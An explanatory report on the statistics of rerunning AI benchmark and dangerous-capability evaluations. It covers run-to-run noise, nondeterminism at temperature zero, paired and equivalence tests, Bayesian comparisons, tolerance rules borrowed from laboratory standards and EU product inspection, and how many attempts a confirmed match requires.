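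A low correlation doesn't mean that a score moves a lot, so anyone judging a rerun also needs to know the variation in points. Mustahsan and colleagues label a correlation below 0.50 as poor reliability. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had a correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variance was chance from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.63. But GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the questions, which leaves little room for variation, while GPT-5 solved 44.2%. The standard deviation of a single run works out at about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5.

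Scores on very small tests can vary greatly from run to run. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran four fairly small DeepSeek reasoning models 64 times on GPQA Diamond and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model scored from 36.7% to 70.0% on AIME 2024, and from 47.0% to 63.6% on GPQA Diamond. Its AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 9.3 points.

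Sun and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure, and the new 64-run averages differed from the old ones by at most 1.4 points on any test. The largest difference was for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, where the spread of single runs implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for the difference between two such averages. This is about as much agreement as we would expect from the variance formula.

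Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, tested the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This spread may reflect the settings as well as chance, but Epoch adds that scores vary "in this range" even with the same implementation. Epoch found the differences statistically insignificant because the benchmark has only 198 questions. It doesn't specify which error bar it used, and if it used the usual one, it could have missed real effects that comparing scores question by question would detect.

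### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the word with the highest probability, but the same prompt often still doesn't produce the same output every time. This is because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores only a limited number of digits, so the rounding depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first.

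A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of the model's calculations. This usually has no effect, but when two words are almost tied, those digits decide which one the model picks, and that word influences everything it writes afterwards. The International Network, or NAAIMES, warns in *Best Practice* that batching causes variation even at temperature zero, and it recommends several attempts per task. The way a provider spreads a model over its chips can also affect scores. When Sun and colleagues used two chips instead of one, scores changed by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction.

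Bjarnason and colleagues traced the effect in two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same programming task at temperature zero. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the 94th, the model proposed to "search" for a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source in the second. In the first run it looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it looked through a whole folder and solved the task.

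Setting the temperature to zero only delayed such splits. For DeepSWE-preview on one harness, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The standard deviation of the scores rose for four of the six model-harness pairs and fell for none, though with ten runs each the rises could be chance.

Changing the temperature can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's average on that harness dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An outside body that chose temperature zero for reproducibility could therefore create an 11-point gap through that choice alone. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even where doing so would make the output deterministic. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time would then always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time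 would always be wrong. If success rates were spread evenly before, this would eliminate the variance within questions but triple the variance between them.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices, has a similar drawback because it repeats one lucky or unlucky draw instead of averaging over many. Sun and colleagues tried 16 seeds and found that scores differed far more between seeds than between their two 64-run averages.

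### What NIST's mixed models add

The variance formula works task by task and requires no assumption about how difficulty varies. Keller and colleagues recommend also considering a generalized linear mixed model. In this statistical model, the chance of success depends on the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a standard distribution, typically a bell curve. They fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging alone because they rely on extra assumptions, which testers can only partly check against the data.

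Those narrower intervals help little with a same-task rerun, because it concerns benchmark accuracy, and simple averages and the variance formula are enough for that. The mixed model's estimate of how the variance splits is more useful. In NIST's example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with word problems about small tables and one with questions about whether an argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, while the table questions varied more in difficulty. If both parts had the same number of questions, the usual error bars would be about equal, but the score on the logic questions would move more in a rerun.

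A mixed model can also partly make up for missing repeats if other AI models have attempted the same tasks. It can't separate difficulty from luck using one attempt at each task by a single AI model, but the difficulty of each task can be estimated from the other models' results. Human judgement would be a poor substitute, because on GPQA Diamond the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to difficulty for the language models. An outside body could therefore run several older models on the developer's 40 hacking tasks to judge whether the standard error is closer to 7 points or 11. The estimate would be rough, since different tasks may be hard for a newer model, and repeated attempts by the model under test would be better evidence.

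## Statistical rules for calling two scores a match

The standard error of the 15-point gap in the running example is between about 7 and 11 points. A tester still needs a rule for deciding from the gap and its standard error whether the scores match. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) collects 50 metrics that scientists have used or proposed for judging whether a repeated study agrees with the original. Each metric addresses a different question, so two careful people can look at the same two scores and disagree about whether the rerun succeeded.

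### One set of experiments, five success rates

In the best-known example, from psychology, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). Nearly all of the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time. The team used several criteria to compare the replications with the originals. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. The original effect fell within the replication's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases. The people who ran the replications judged 39% of them successful. When the team combined each original with its replication, 68% of the combined effects were significant.

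Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What should we expect when we replicate?*, counted a replication as consistent if its result fell within the range predicted from the original result, allowing for chance error in both studies. By this criterion, 77% of the replications were consistent.

Each criterion has its own flaw. Under the significance criterion, a replication with a p-value of 0.06 counts as a failure even if its effect is almost as large as the original. Under the confidence-interval criterion, an imprecise replication can count as a success because its interval is wide enough to contain almost any value. Combining the two studies carries any exaggeration in the original into the combined estimate. The 77% figure has a similar weakness. Patil and colleagues point out that an imprecise original is consistent with a broad range of replications, including some that provide little evidence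 of whether the effect exists. Leek (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, also describes the 77% as the share "in (or above)" the expected range. Counting larger effects as matches may not bother a psychologist, but a regulator would be concerned if a rerun scored well above the original, because the developer may have understated a danger.

The replication effects were on average half the size of the originals, and the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs. Chance could explain many of these gaps individually, but it couldn't plausibly explain so many in the same direction.

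A larger project had a similar spread. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 claims from 164 papers, and its success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which of thirteen criteria was used.

The significance criterion doesn't carry over to most reruns of AI evaluations. Psychologists usually test whether an effect exists at all. A model that solved 24 tasks can clearly solve some tasks, so the dispute is about whether the two scores are close enough.

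### Six rules on the running example

The table applies six rules to the developer's score of 24 out of 40 tasks solved and the outside body's score of 18 out of 40. A p-value here is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if nothing has changed between the two runs.

| Rule | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping intervals | Do the two 95% ranges have any values in common? | Yes, from 44.8% to 60.4% |
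| Unpaired test | Would this gap be surprising if the two runs used separate sets of tasks? | No (p about 0.18) |
| Paired test | Did more tasks change in one direction than chance would explain? | p from 0.03 to 0.24, depending on which tasks changed |
| Prediction interval | Is the rerun's score within the range that the original leads one to expect? | No with a standard error of 6.7 points, yes with 9.1 |
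| Equivalence test | Does the evidence show that the true difference is within the tolerance? | No, for a tolerance of 10 points |
| Bayesian posterior | How probable is it that the true difference is within the tolerance? | About 33%, under a common choice of starting assumptions |

Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is far too lenient a test, though it is popular because anyone can do it by looking at a chart. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 times the standard error of a single score. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only 1.41 times that of a single score, so the gap has to reach 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Chance produces a gap that wide about 0.6% of the time, not 5%. In the running example, the intervals would stop overlapping only if the outside body had solved at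 most 12 tasks, half the developer's total.

The unpaired test uses the right standard error for two independent scores. Together, the two parties solved 42 tasks in 80 attempts, or 52.5%. If that is the true rate for both, the standard error of the difference is 11.2 points, and a 15-point gap has a p-value of about 0.18. Like the 11.0-point figure calculated earlier, this standard error suits a rerun on new tasks but is usually too large for a rerun on the same ones.

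The test is also easy to misread. A p-value of 0.18 means that the data are compatible with no change, which is much weaker than showing that nothing changed. Suppose the evaluation had only ten tasks, and the model solved six in the developer's run and three in the outside body's. The gap would be 30 points, and the same formula would again give a p-value of 0.18. If the outside body calls every non-significant gap a match, smaller evaluations will match more easily, and a developer that wants its results to match will have a reason to publish very short tests.

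A prediction interval is the range in which a rerun should fall 95% of the time if nothing has changed. It extends 1.96 standard errors of the difference above and below the original score. With the smaller standard error of 6.7 points, the range is 46.9% to 73.1%, so the outside body's 45% falls just outside it. With a standard error of 9.1 points, the figure for evenly spread success rates, the range starts at 42.2% and includes the rerun.

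Leek, Patil and Peng (2015), in *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, prefer a prediction interval, which accounts for chance error in both runs, to a confidence interval, which accounts for it in only one. If the two scores are independent and equally precise, checking one against the other's 95% confidence interval will wrongly show a mismatch about 17% of the time.

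*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* explains that a replication outside the 95% prediction interval differs from the original at the 5% significance level, so the interval adds no information to a test for a difference. Its advantage is that it can be calculated before the replication takes place, from the original result and the two sample sizes, as Spence and Stanley (2016) show in *Prediction Interval*. An outside body could announce in advance that it expects 19 to 29 solved tasks, and nobody could accuse it of changing the range after seeing the result.

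The rule fails when the original is noisy. With ten tasks instead of 40, the range would be twice as wide, and a rerun could score anywhere from 34% to 86% without contradicting the developer's result. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* found 58% of 97 effects successful by this rule, but describes it as ironic that a more uncertain original is harder for a replication to disconfirm.

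### Pairing the results task by task

If the developer shares its task-level results, the outside body can look only at the tasks whose outcome changed between the two runs, which is better than comparing totals. A task is "lost" if the model solved it in the original but not in the rerun, and "gained" if the reverse happened. The gap of six tasks means the model lost six more than it gained, but it could have lost six and gained none, or lost twelve and gained six.

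If the model's success rate on a task is p in both runs, the chance of solving it and then failing it (a loss) is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of failing it and then solving it (a gain). So when nothing has changed, every flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, however hard the task is. The number of losses among the flips then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The exact McNemar test, a version of the test McNemar published in 1947, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For six losses and no gains, the probability of six heads in a row is 1/64, and including the equally extreme case of six tails doubles it to about 0.03.

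| Lost, gained | p (exact McNemar) | Standard error of the difference | 90% interval for the true drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0 | 0.03 | 5.6 points | 6 to 24 points |
| 8, 2 | 0.11 | 7.5 points | 3 to 27 points |
| 12, 6 | 0.24 | 10.3 points | −2 to 32 points |

With b losses and c gains on N tasks, the standard error in the table is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, so the number of flips (b + c) helps show which standard error is realistic. On average, about seven tasks would flip if the model had a 90% success rate on 25 tasks and 10% on the other 15, compared with about 20 if its success rate were 50% on every task.

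In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this test for engineers who want to know whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. They tested a small Llama model on six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 questions. Repeating exactly the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers between right and wrong. Switching to different serving software, a different type of chip or a single chip flipped between 2.4% and 2.8%. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points in any of these reruns, and the test flagged none of them.

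Kübler and colleagues then stored part of the model's working memory in a less precise number format. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the paired test gave a standard error of 0.19 points and a p-value of about 0.00002. If they had treated the two scores as independent, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and this real loss would have been much harder to distinguish from noise.

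Kübler and colleagues compared their test with two fixed cut-offs used informally in earlier work, and both did worse. One flags a model if its accuracy drops by more than 2 points, and the other flags it if at least 5% of its answers flip. The 2-point rule missed the 0.79-point loss. The 5% rule flagged a different compressed version, in which 8.7% of answers had flipped but accuracy hadn't fallen. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out.

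Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they care only about whether a model got worse. This halves the p-value when the score has dropped, so six losses and no gains would give 0.016 instead of 0.03. An outside body that tests for dangerous capabilities should normally use a two-sided test, since a rerun that scores higher than the original matters at least as much as one that scores lower. It has to choose between the two tests before it sees the results.

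If five or fewer tasks change result between the runs, the paired test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, even when all the changes go in the same direction. This form of the test also needs a single pass or fail for each task. For partial credit, or for averages over several attempts, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. This test swaps the original and rerun results on randomly chosen tasks, thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

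A significant result doesn't show what caused the difference. One compressed version of a larger Llama model dropped from 57% to 18%, which the test flagged. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same version in other serving software, the drop was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in the first serving program.

### Showing that two scores agree

Tests for a difference assume that nothing has changed and look for evidence against that assumption. An outside body that wants to confirm a developer's score has to assume instead that the scores differ by more than the tolerance, and look for evidence that they don't. The tolerance might be 10 points, for example, though how to choose it is a separate question.

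An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one of the claim that the true score fell by 10 points or more and one of the claim that it rose by 10 points or more. If the tester can reject both claims at the 5% level, the two scores agree to within the 10-point tolerance. The tester can get the same answer more quickly by calculating the 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies between −10 and +10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

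With the standard error of 6.7 points, the 90% interval for the drop is 15 ± 1.645 × 6.7, or about 4 to 26 points. Only part of this interval is inside the tolerance, so the outside body can't conclude either that the scores agree or that they don't. The data are compatible with a true drop of 5 points, which would be acceptable, and with one of 20 points, which would not.

The 90% interval therefore leads to three verdicts:

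- **Match:** the whole interval lies within the tolerance.
- **Discrepancy:** the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, on one side.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes values on both sides of the tolerance limit.

If the standard error is right, this rule will produce a match no more than about 5% of the time when the true difference is larger than the tolerance, and a discrepancy no more than about 5% of the time when it is smaller. The rule therefore favors neither party when the evidence is thin.

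The verdict can differ from the result of a significance test. All three splits in the McNemar table are inconclusive with a 10-point tolerance, including the one with a p-value of 0.03. That p-value is fair evidence that something changed, but the change might be only 6 points. In large tests, a significant difference can still be a match. The 0.79-point loss that Kübler and colleagues detected is highly significant, but its 90% interval is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so it is a match under any tolerance above 1.1 points.

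Applying the rule before the rerun can save effort. With a standard error of 6.7 points, a discrepancy requires a gap of at least nine tasks, so the outside body would have to solve 15 or fewer. A match is impossible, because even if the outside body solved exactly 24 tasks, matching the developer's score, the interval would run from −11 to +11 points and exceed the tolerance on both sides. Anyone hoping to confirm the developer's score should therefore plan for more attempts.

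### A probability for the difference

People often misread a p-value of 0.18 as an 18% chance that the scores agree. A Bayesian analysis does produce a number of that kind. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend one for small tests that takes a few lines of code. For each run separately, the tester starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, an assumption called the prior. After s successes in n attempts, the updated belief about the rate, or posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, which here gives Beta(25, 17) for the original and Beta(19, 23) for the rerun. The tester then draws thousands of pairs of rates from the two distributions and subtracts one rate from the other in each pair.

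For the running example, the original rate is higher in about 91% of the pairs. The two rates are within 10 points of each other in about 33% of the pairs, the rerun is lower by more than 10 points in about 66%, and it is higher by more than 10 points in about 1%. These percentages are easier to use than a verdict of "inconclusive", because a decision-maker can weigh a two-in-three chance of a real drop of more than 10 points against the consequences of acting on it.

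The analysis above does not account for both runs using the same tasks. With the smaller standard error of 6.7 points, and if all differences are considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the difference is within the tolerance falls from 33% to about 23%. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired version, which they prefer when task-level results are available.

The method's weakness is its prior. It treats the two rates as independent and equally likely to take any value, which implies only a 19% chance, before any data, that they are within 10 points of each other. That is reasonable for two unrelated models but strange for a second test of the same model on the same tasks. Someone else might start with a 50% belief that the rate has not changed at all. Counts of 24 and 18 are about 1.5 times as likely under one common rate as under two unrelated rates, so that person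 would end up with a 60% belief in no change and a probability of about 74% that the rates are within the tolerance.

The same counts give 33% or 74%, depending on what the judge believed beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues answer the usual complaint about priors by using a flat one, so that the error bars depend on the benchmark results rather than on strong expectations about a model. That works well for a single score, but when comparing two scores, a flat prior on each rate builds in an assumption about how often reruns match. An outside body that uses this method should publish its prior and tolerance before the rerun starts. It can keep the three verdicts by requiring a 95% probability that the difference is inside the tolerance for a match, and a 95% probability that it is outside for a discrepancy. None of the probabilities here comes close to either threshold, so the running example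 remains inconclusive.

### Few tasks and few attempts

Most of the calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time. The interval also fails when a model solves all or none of the tasks, because the estimated standard error is then zero, which would mean that the tester knows the true rate with certainty.

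Critics of the usual interval recommend the Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that still gives sensible results near 0 and 100%. For 24 solved tasks out of 40, the Wilson formula changes the interval only slightly, from 44.8–75.2% to 44.6–73.7%. For 40 out of 40, the usual interval contains only 100%, while the Wilson interval extends down to 91%. The objection therefore matters more for dangerous-capability evaluations than the running example suggests, because a model often solves almost none of the tasks when a capability is new and almost all of them a year later.

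The main simulations drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which may give that method an advantage. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones, and often did better. They accept that the usual method works for large tests, but deliberately don't name a size at which it becomes safe.

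For very small counts, a tester can use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the bell curve. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing them between the two runs would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Its false-alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, though Bowyer and colleagues note that it tends to be too conservative. For scores of 24 and 18 out of 40, it gives a p-value of 0.26, compared with 0.18 using the bell curve.

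Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much this matters with ten attempts. One AISI test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports six of ten. This was not a rerun of the same model, because AISI had since received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. But the counts are typical of what an outside body would have to compare in a real rerun.

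The success rate doubled from 30% to 60%, but a difference this large would not be unusual between two identical checkpoints. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.37, and the bell-curve formula gives 0.18. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, because it also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint never completed that network.

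If the model succeeded in three of ten attempts originally and failed all ten in a true rerun, the p-value would still be about 0.21, even though many readers would see a plain failure to reproduce the result. Ten failures also don't show that the model can't carry out the attack. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time, so any rate up to 26% is consistent with the rerun at the usual 95% confidence level.

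Comparing the steps completed in each attempt would use far more of the evidence than counting only complete successes. In the first evaluation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Pairing can't help here, because there is only one task and no reason to match any particular attempt with another.

### Epoch's check of eight developers

Epoch AI has published one of the few systematic comparisons of developers' scores with independent ones. For each of eight companies, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with its own. It treated its own score as the true value and tested whether the developer's score differed from it by more than Epoch's standard error would explain. The p-values ranged from 0.32 to 0.95. Epoch concluded that most reported scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation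 seems to be rare.

The p-values alone don't support that conclusion. Epoch's standard errors are between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a typical developer's score would have to be off by more than 5 points before the test flagged the difference. If a company had inflated its score by 3 points, the test would have detected it only about one time in five. The table instead applies the three-verdict rule to Epoch's scores and standard errors, with a tolerance of 5 points.

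| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | −2.4 to 4.8 | match |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | −3.6 to 7.0 | inconclusive |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | −5.5 to 5.1 | inconclusive |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | −1.8 to 7.4 | inconclusive |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | −2.8 to 3.8 | match |
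| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | −2.7 to 5.9 | inconclusive |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | −4.0 to 4.8 | match |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | −7.1 to 1.7 | inconclusive |

Only three of the eight are matches. All eight would match with a tolerance of 10 points, and none would with a tolerance of 2 points. DeepSeek's difference is the smallest in the table, but its verdict is inconclusive because Epoch's standard error for that model is among the largest.

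The intervals are only approximate. Epoch's method leaves out the chance error in the developers' scores, which makes the intervals too narrow. But its standard errors seem to include variation from the choice of questions, which makes the intervals too wide because both sides used the same questions. Question-by-question results from the developers would resolve both problems.

Pooling the eight comparisons is more informative than judging them one at a time, as it was in psychology. Six of the eight differences are positive, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. The average difference is about 0.7 points in the developers' favour, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5. Mistral hadn't published a score of its own, and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the average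 rises to 1.1 points and the interval runs from −0.9 to 3.1. The data are therefore evidence against an average inflation of 4 points or more among these companies, but they are compatible with 1 or 2 points.

Even a clearly positive average difference wouldn't have shown that the developers exaggerated. If something in Epoch's setup lowered every model's score by a point, all eight differences would shift in the same direction, and adding more companies wouldn't average the error out. Epoch acknowledges that its analysis can't detect this kind of bias.

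## How wide the tolerance should be and how many attempts it takes

In Epoch's comparison, the same evidence gave eight, three or no matches, depending on the tolerance. The 10-point tolerance in the running example is also a choice and needs a justification.

### Noise, consequences and convention

A tester could base the tolerance on observed noise and count any gap as a match if it is no wider than chance would usually produce, say 1.96 standard errors of the difference. This rewards a developer for testing less, because a noisier original result allows a wider gap to count as a match. Suppose the outside body makes ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks from the earlier example, with success rates of 90% on 25 of them and 10% on the other 15. If the developer also made ten attempts per task, the tolerance is 4.2 points. If the developer made only one, the tolerance is 9.8 points,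 and if it also cut the test to ten tasks of the same mix, the tolerance is 19.5 points.

The standard error already accounts for noise. If the tolerance is also based on noise, a noisy original produces a match where the three-verdict rule would otherwise make the result inconclusive.

The tolerance could instead depend on the consequence of an error. Suppose the developer must add expensive safeguards once the model solves 70% of the tasks. Its reported 60% could be up to 10 points too low without changing whether it must add them, so 10 points is a reasonable tolerance. If the threshold were 62%, the tolerance would have to be 2 points. This ties the tolerance to the reason for running the test, but it only works if the threshold is a score on this evaluation. It also gives a wider tolerance to a developer that understates its score. With a threshold of 70%, a reported score of 45% would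 have a tolerance of 25 points, so the rule needs an upper limit.

The last option is a fixed convention, such as 10 percentage points for every evaluation. It is arbitrary, but both parties know it beforehand and neither can widen it later. However, the significance of a 10-point difference depends on the starting score. A rise from 50% to 60% is modest, but a model that goes from 2% to 12% succeeds six times as often.

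The best arrangement is probably a fixed limit on how far apart the scores may be, which the regulator lowers when the score is close to a threshold or to zero. Noise then affects how many attempts the parties have to make, but not the limit.

### Tolerances in laboratories

Testing laboratories address this problem with ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), which defines two limits on the difference between two single results. Both limits apply to results obtained with the same method on identical test items, and two such results should differ by no more than the limit 95% of the time. The repeatability limit, r, is for measurements repeated within a short time by one operator in one laboratory with the same equipment. The reproducibility limit, R, is for measurements made in different laboratories by different operators with different equipment.

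Each limit is 2.8 times the standard deviation of results under those conditions. The factor is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, which ISO rounds up to give non-statisticians a rule of thumb.

These limits are based on noise, but a laboratory can't widen them by working carelessly, because the standard deviations come from a separate experiment in which many laboratories measured the same material. ISO therefore restricts this way of checking results to standardized methods with known standard deviations.

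When the laboratories compare averages of n₁ and n₂ results, the limit becomes

√(R² − r²(1 − 1/(2n₁) − 1/(2n₂)))

As the number of runs on each side grows, the limit falls towards √(R² − r²), which reflects lasting differences between laboratories. Suppose that single runs of the hacking test have a standard deviation of 4.7 points within one organisation, and that differences between organisations' setups have a standard deviation of 3 points. The limit is then 15.7 points for two single runs and 9.4 with ten runs on each side, and no number of runs will bring it below 8.4. The variance formula for reruns leaves out the differences between setups, so it somewhat overstates how much repetition can help.

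If a difference exceeds the limit, ISO treats all the measurements behind it, both earlier and later, as suspect and calls for further investigation. This principle applies well to AI evaluations.

The numbers don't carry over to AI evaluations, because someone would first have to measure R for each one. ISO warns that the 95% level can be considerably off when fewer than 30 laboratories took part in the experiment, and it would be hard to find 30 organisations equipped to run the same dangerous-capability evaluation. In a newer edition of that part, ISO also specifies that the method for estimating the standard deviations is meant for procedures in regular use in several laboratories, but AI developers often revise their tests between models.

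### Tolerances in product inspection

EU ecodesign rules are closer to the case of a regulator checking a developer. A manufacturer declares how much power its product uses, and a national authority buys one and measures it. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016) sets out the procedure for many product types. For one group of products, the measured consumption may exceed the declared value by at most 10%, or by at most 0.10 watts if the consumption is 1 watt or less. Lower consumption always passes. Authorities may not use any other tolerance.

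An authority first tests a single unit. If that unit fails, it tests three more and compares their average with the same limit. If the average also fails, the product model doesn't comply. A manufacturer doesn't get this second round of tests if its declared value is better than the measurements in its own technical file.

The two stages favour the manufacturer. If a product's true consumption is exactly at the limit and measurement errors are symmetric and independent, it has a 50% chance of passing the first stage and, if it fails, a 50% chance of passing the second, so it passes 75% of the time. Under the three-verdict rule, a true difference exactly at the tolerance would produce a match at most about 5% of the time.

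The Commission wrote the 2016 regulation because some manufacturers had used the tolerances themselves. ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, describes how they added the tolerance to their measured values to meet a requirement or reach a better energy class. The regulation allows only the authorities to use the tolerances. Manufacturers may not use them to set declared values or to interpret those values in their own favour. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1782* (2019) repeats the ban.

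An AI developer would have the same temptation. If safeguards become compulsory at 65% and the tolerance is 10 points, a developer that measured 68% could report 60% and expect a rerun to count as a match. Any rule for AI evaluations should require developers to report the score they measured and let only the outside body use the tolerance.

A regulator should also introduce such a ban early. The Commission left three lighting regulations unchanged because industry data indicated that many types of lamp would disappear from the market if manufacturers had to stop using the tolerances.

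DIGITALEUROPE (2016), which speaks for the technology industry, supported letting only the authorities use the tolerances but objected to measuring them from the declared value instead of the legal limit. A product declared at 0.30 watts and measured at 0.45 would fail even if the law allowed 0.50. The objection has some merit, but a regulator that relies on declarations needs to know when they are wrong. An AI developer that reports 40% when a rerun gives 55% has a problem with its testing, even if both scores are below a threshold of 70%.

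A tolerance set as a percentage of the declared value would work badly for AI scores. Ten per cent of a 5% success rate is half a point, while ten per cent of a 90% success rate is 9 points. If the same results were reported as failure rates, the tolerances would be 9.5 points and 1 point. The ecodesign rules avoid tiny tolerances by switching to a fixed 0.10 watts for small values. For success rates, it is simpler to set every tolerance in percentage points.

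### Tolerances in hardware benchmarks

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. A company could make its system faster but less accurate by storing numbers less precisely. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* therefore lists accuracy targets, many set at 99% of the accuracy of a reference version that uses 32-bit arithmetic. Each target is a fixed convention and sets only a minimum, since nobody objects to higher accuracy.

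A tolerance of 1% would be impractical for the hacking test. The rerun would have to reach 59.4%, so it would fail if it solved even one fewer of the 40 tasks. To show a match that close, the original and the rerun would each need more than 1,000 attempts per task.

MLPerf's training benchmarks handle chance in a way that is easier to copy. They measure how long it takes to train a model to a set quality, and that time varies from run to run. In the version for scientific computing, MLCommons has each company repeat the training a prescribed number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. Dell Technologies, an MLPerf participant, lists minimum numbers of runs for one round that range from 3 for a large language model to 40 for a medical imaging model. For another round, Dell explains that the number depends on how much the results vary, how much each run costs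 and how likely training is to succeed.

A regulator could likewise set a minimum number of attempts for each evaluation, with higher minimums for noisier tests.

### How many attempts a match takes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects something true, and testers often plan for 80%. Here, that means an 80% chance of declaring a match when nothing has changed between the two runs.

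The outside body can declare a match only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 10 points of zero, so the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors must be less than 10 points. When the true difference is zero, the observed gap is smaller than 1.28 standard errors 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of declaring a match in that case, the outside body needs a standard error of at most 10 / (1.645 + 1.28), or about 3.4 points.

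If each side makes m attempts at each of 40 tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2/(40m) times the average of p(1 − p), where p is a task's success rate. For the 25 easy and 15 hard tasks, that average is 0.09, and the standard error falls to 3.4 points at about 4 attempts per task. If every success rate is near 50%, the average is 0.25, and reaching the same standard error takes about 11 attempts per task.

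| Tolerance | Attempts per task on each side, 25 tasks at 90% and 15 at 10% | Attempts per task on each side, all tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 | 3 |
| 10 points | 4 | 11 |
| 5 points | 16 | 43 |
| 2 points | 97 | 268 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of attempts needed, which is the main practical objection to a tight tolerance near a threshold. The numbers of attempts in the right-hand column are enough whatever the true success rates are, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. A tester who knows nothing about those rates should plan for 11 attempts at a tolerance of 10 points.

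A rerun needs more attempts when the true score has changed by an acceptable amount. If it has dropped by 5 points, an 80% chance of a match within 10 points takes 12 attempts per task for the easy-and-hard mix and 31 if all rates are 50%. The same numbers of attempts give an 80% chance of declaring a discrepancy if the true drop is 15 points, the gap in the running example.

In a rerun on the same tasks, only the total number of attempts matters. Four attempts at each of 40 tasks reduce the noise as much as one attempt at each of 160 similar tasks. A single long task is therefore a poor basis for a tolerance on success rates. For one simulated network attack with a success rate near 50%, the original evaluation and the rerun would each need about 430 attempts to show a match within 10 percentage points.

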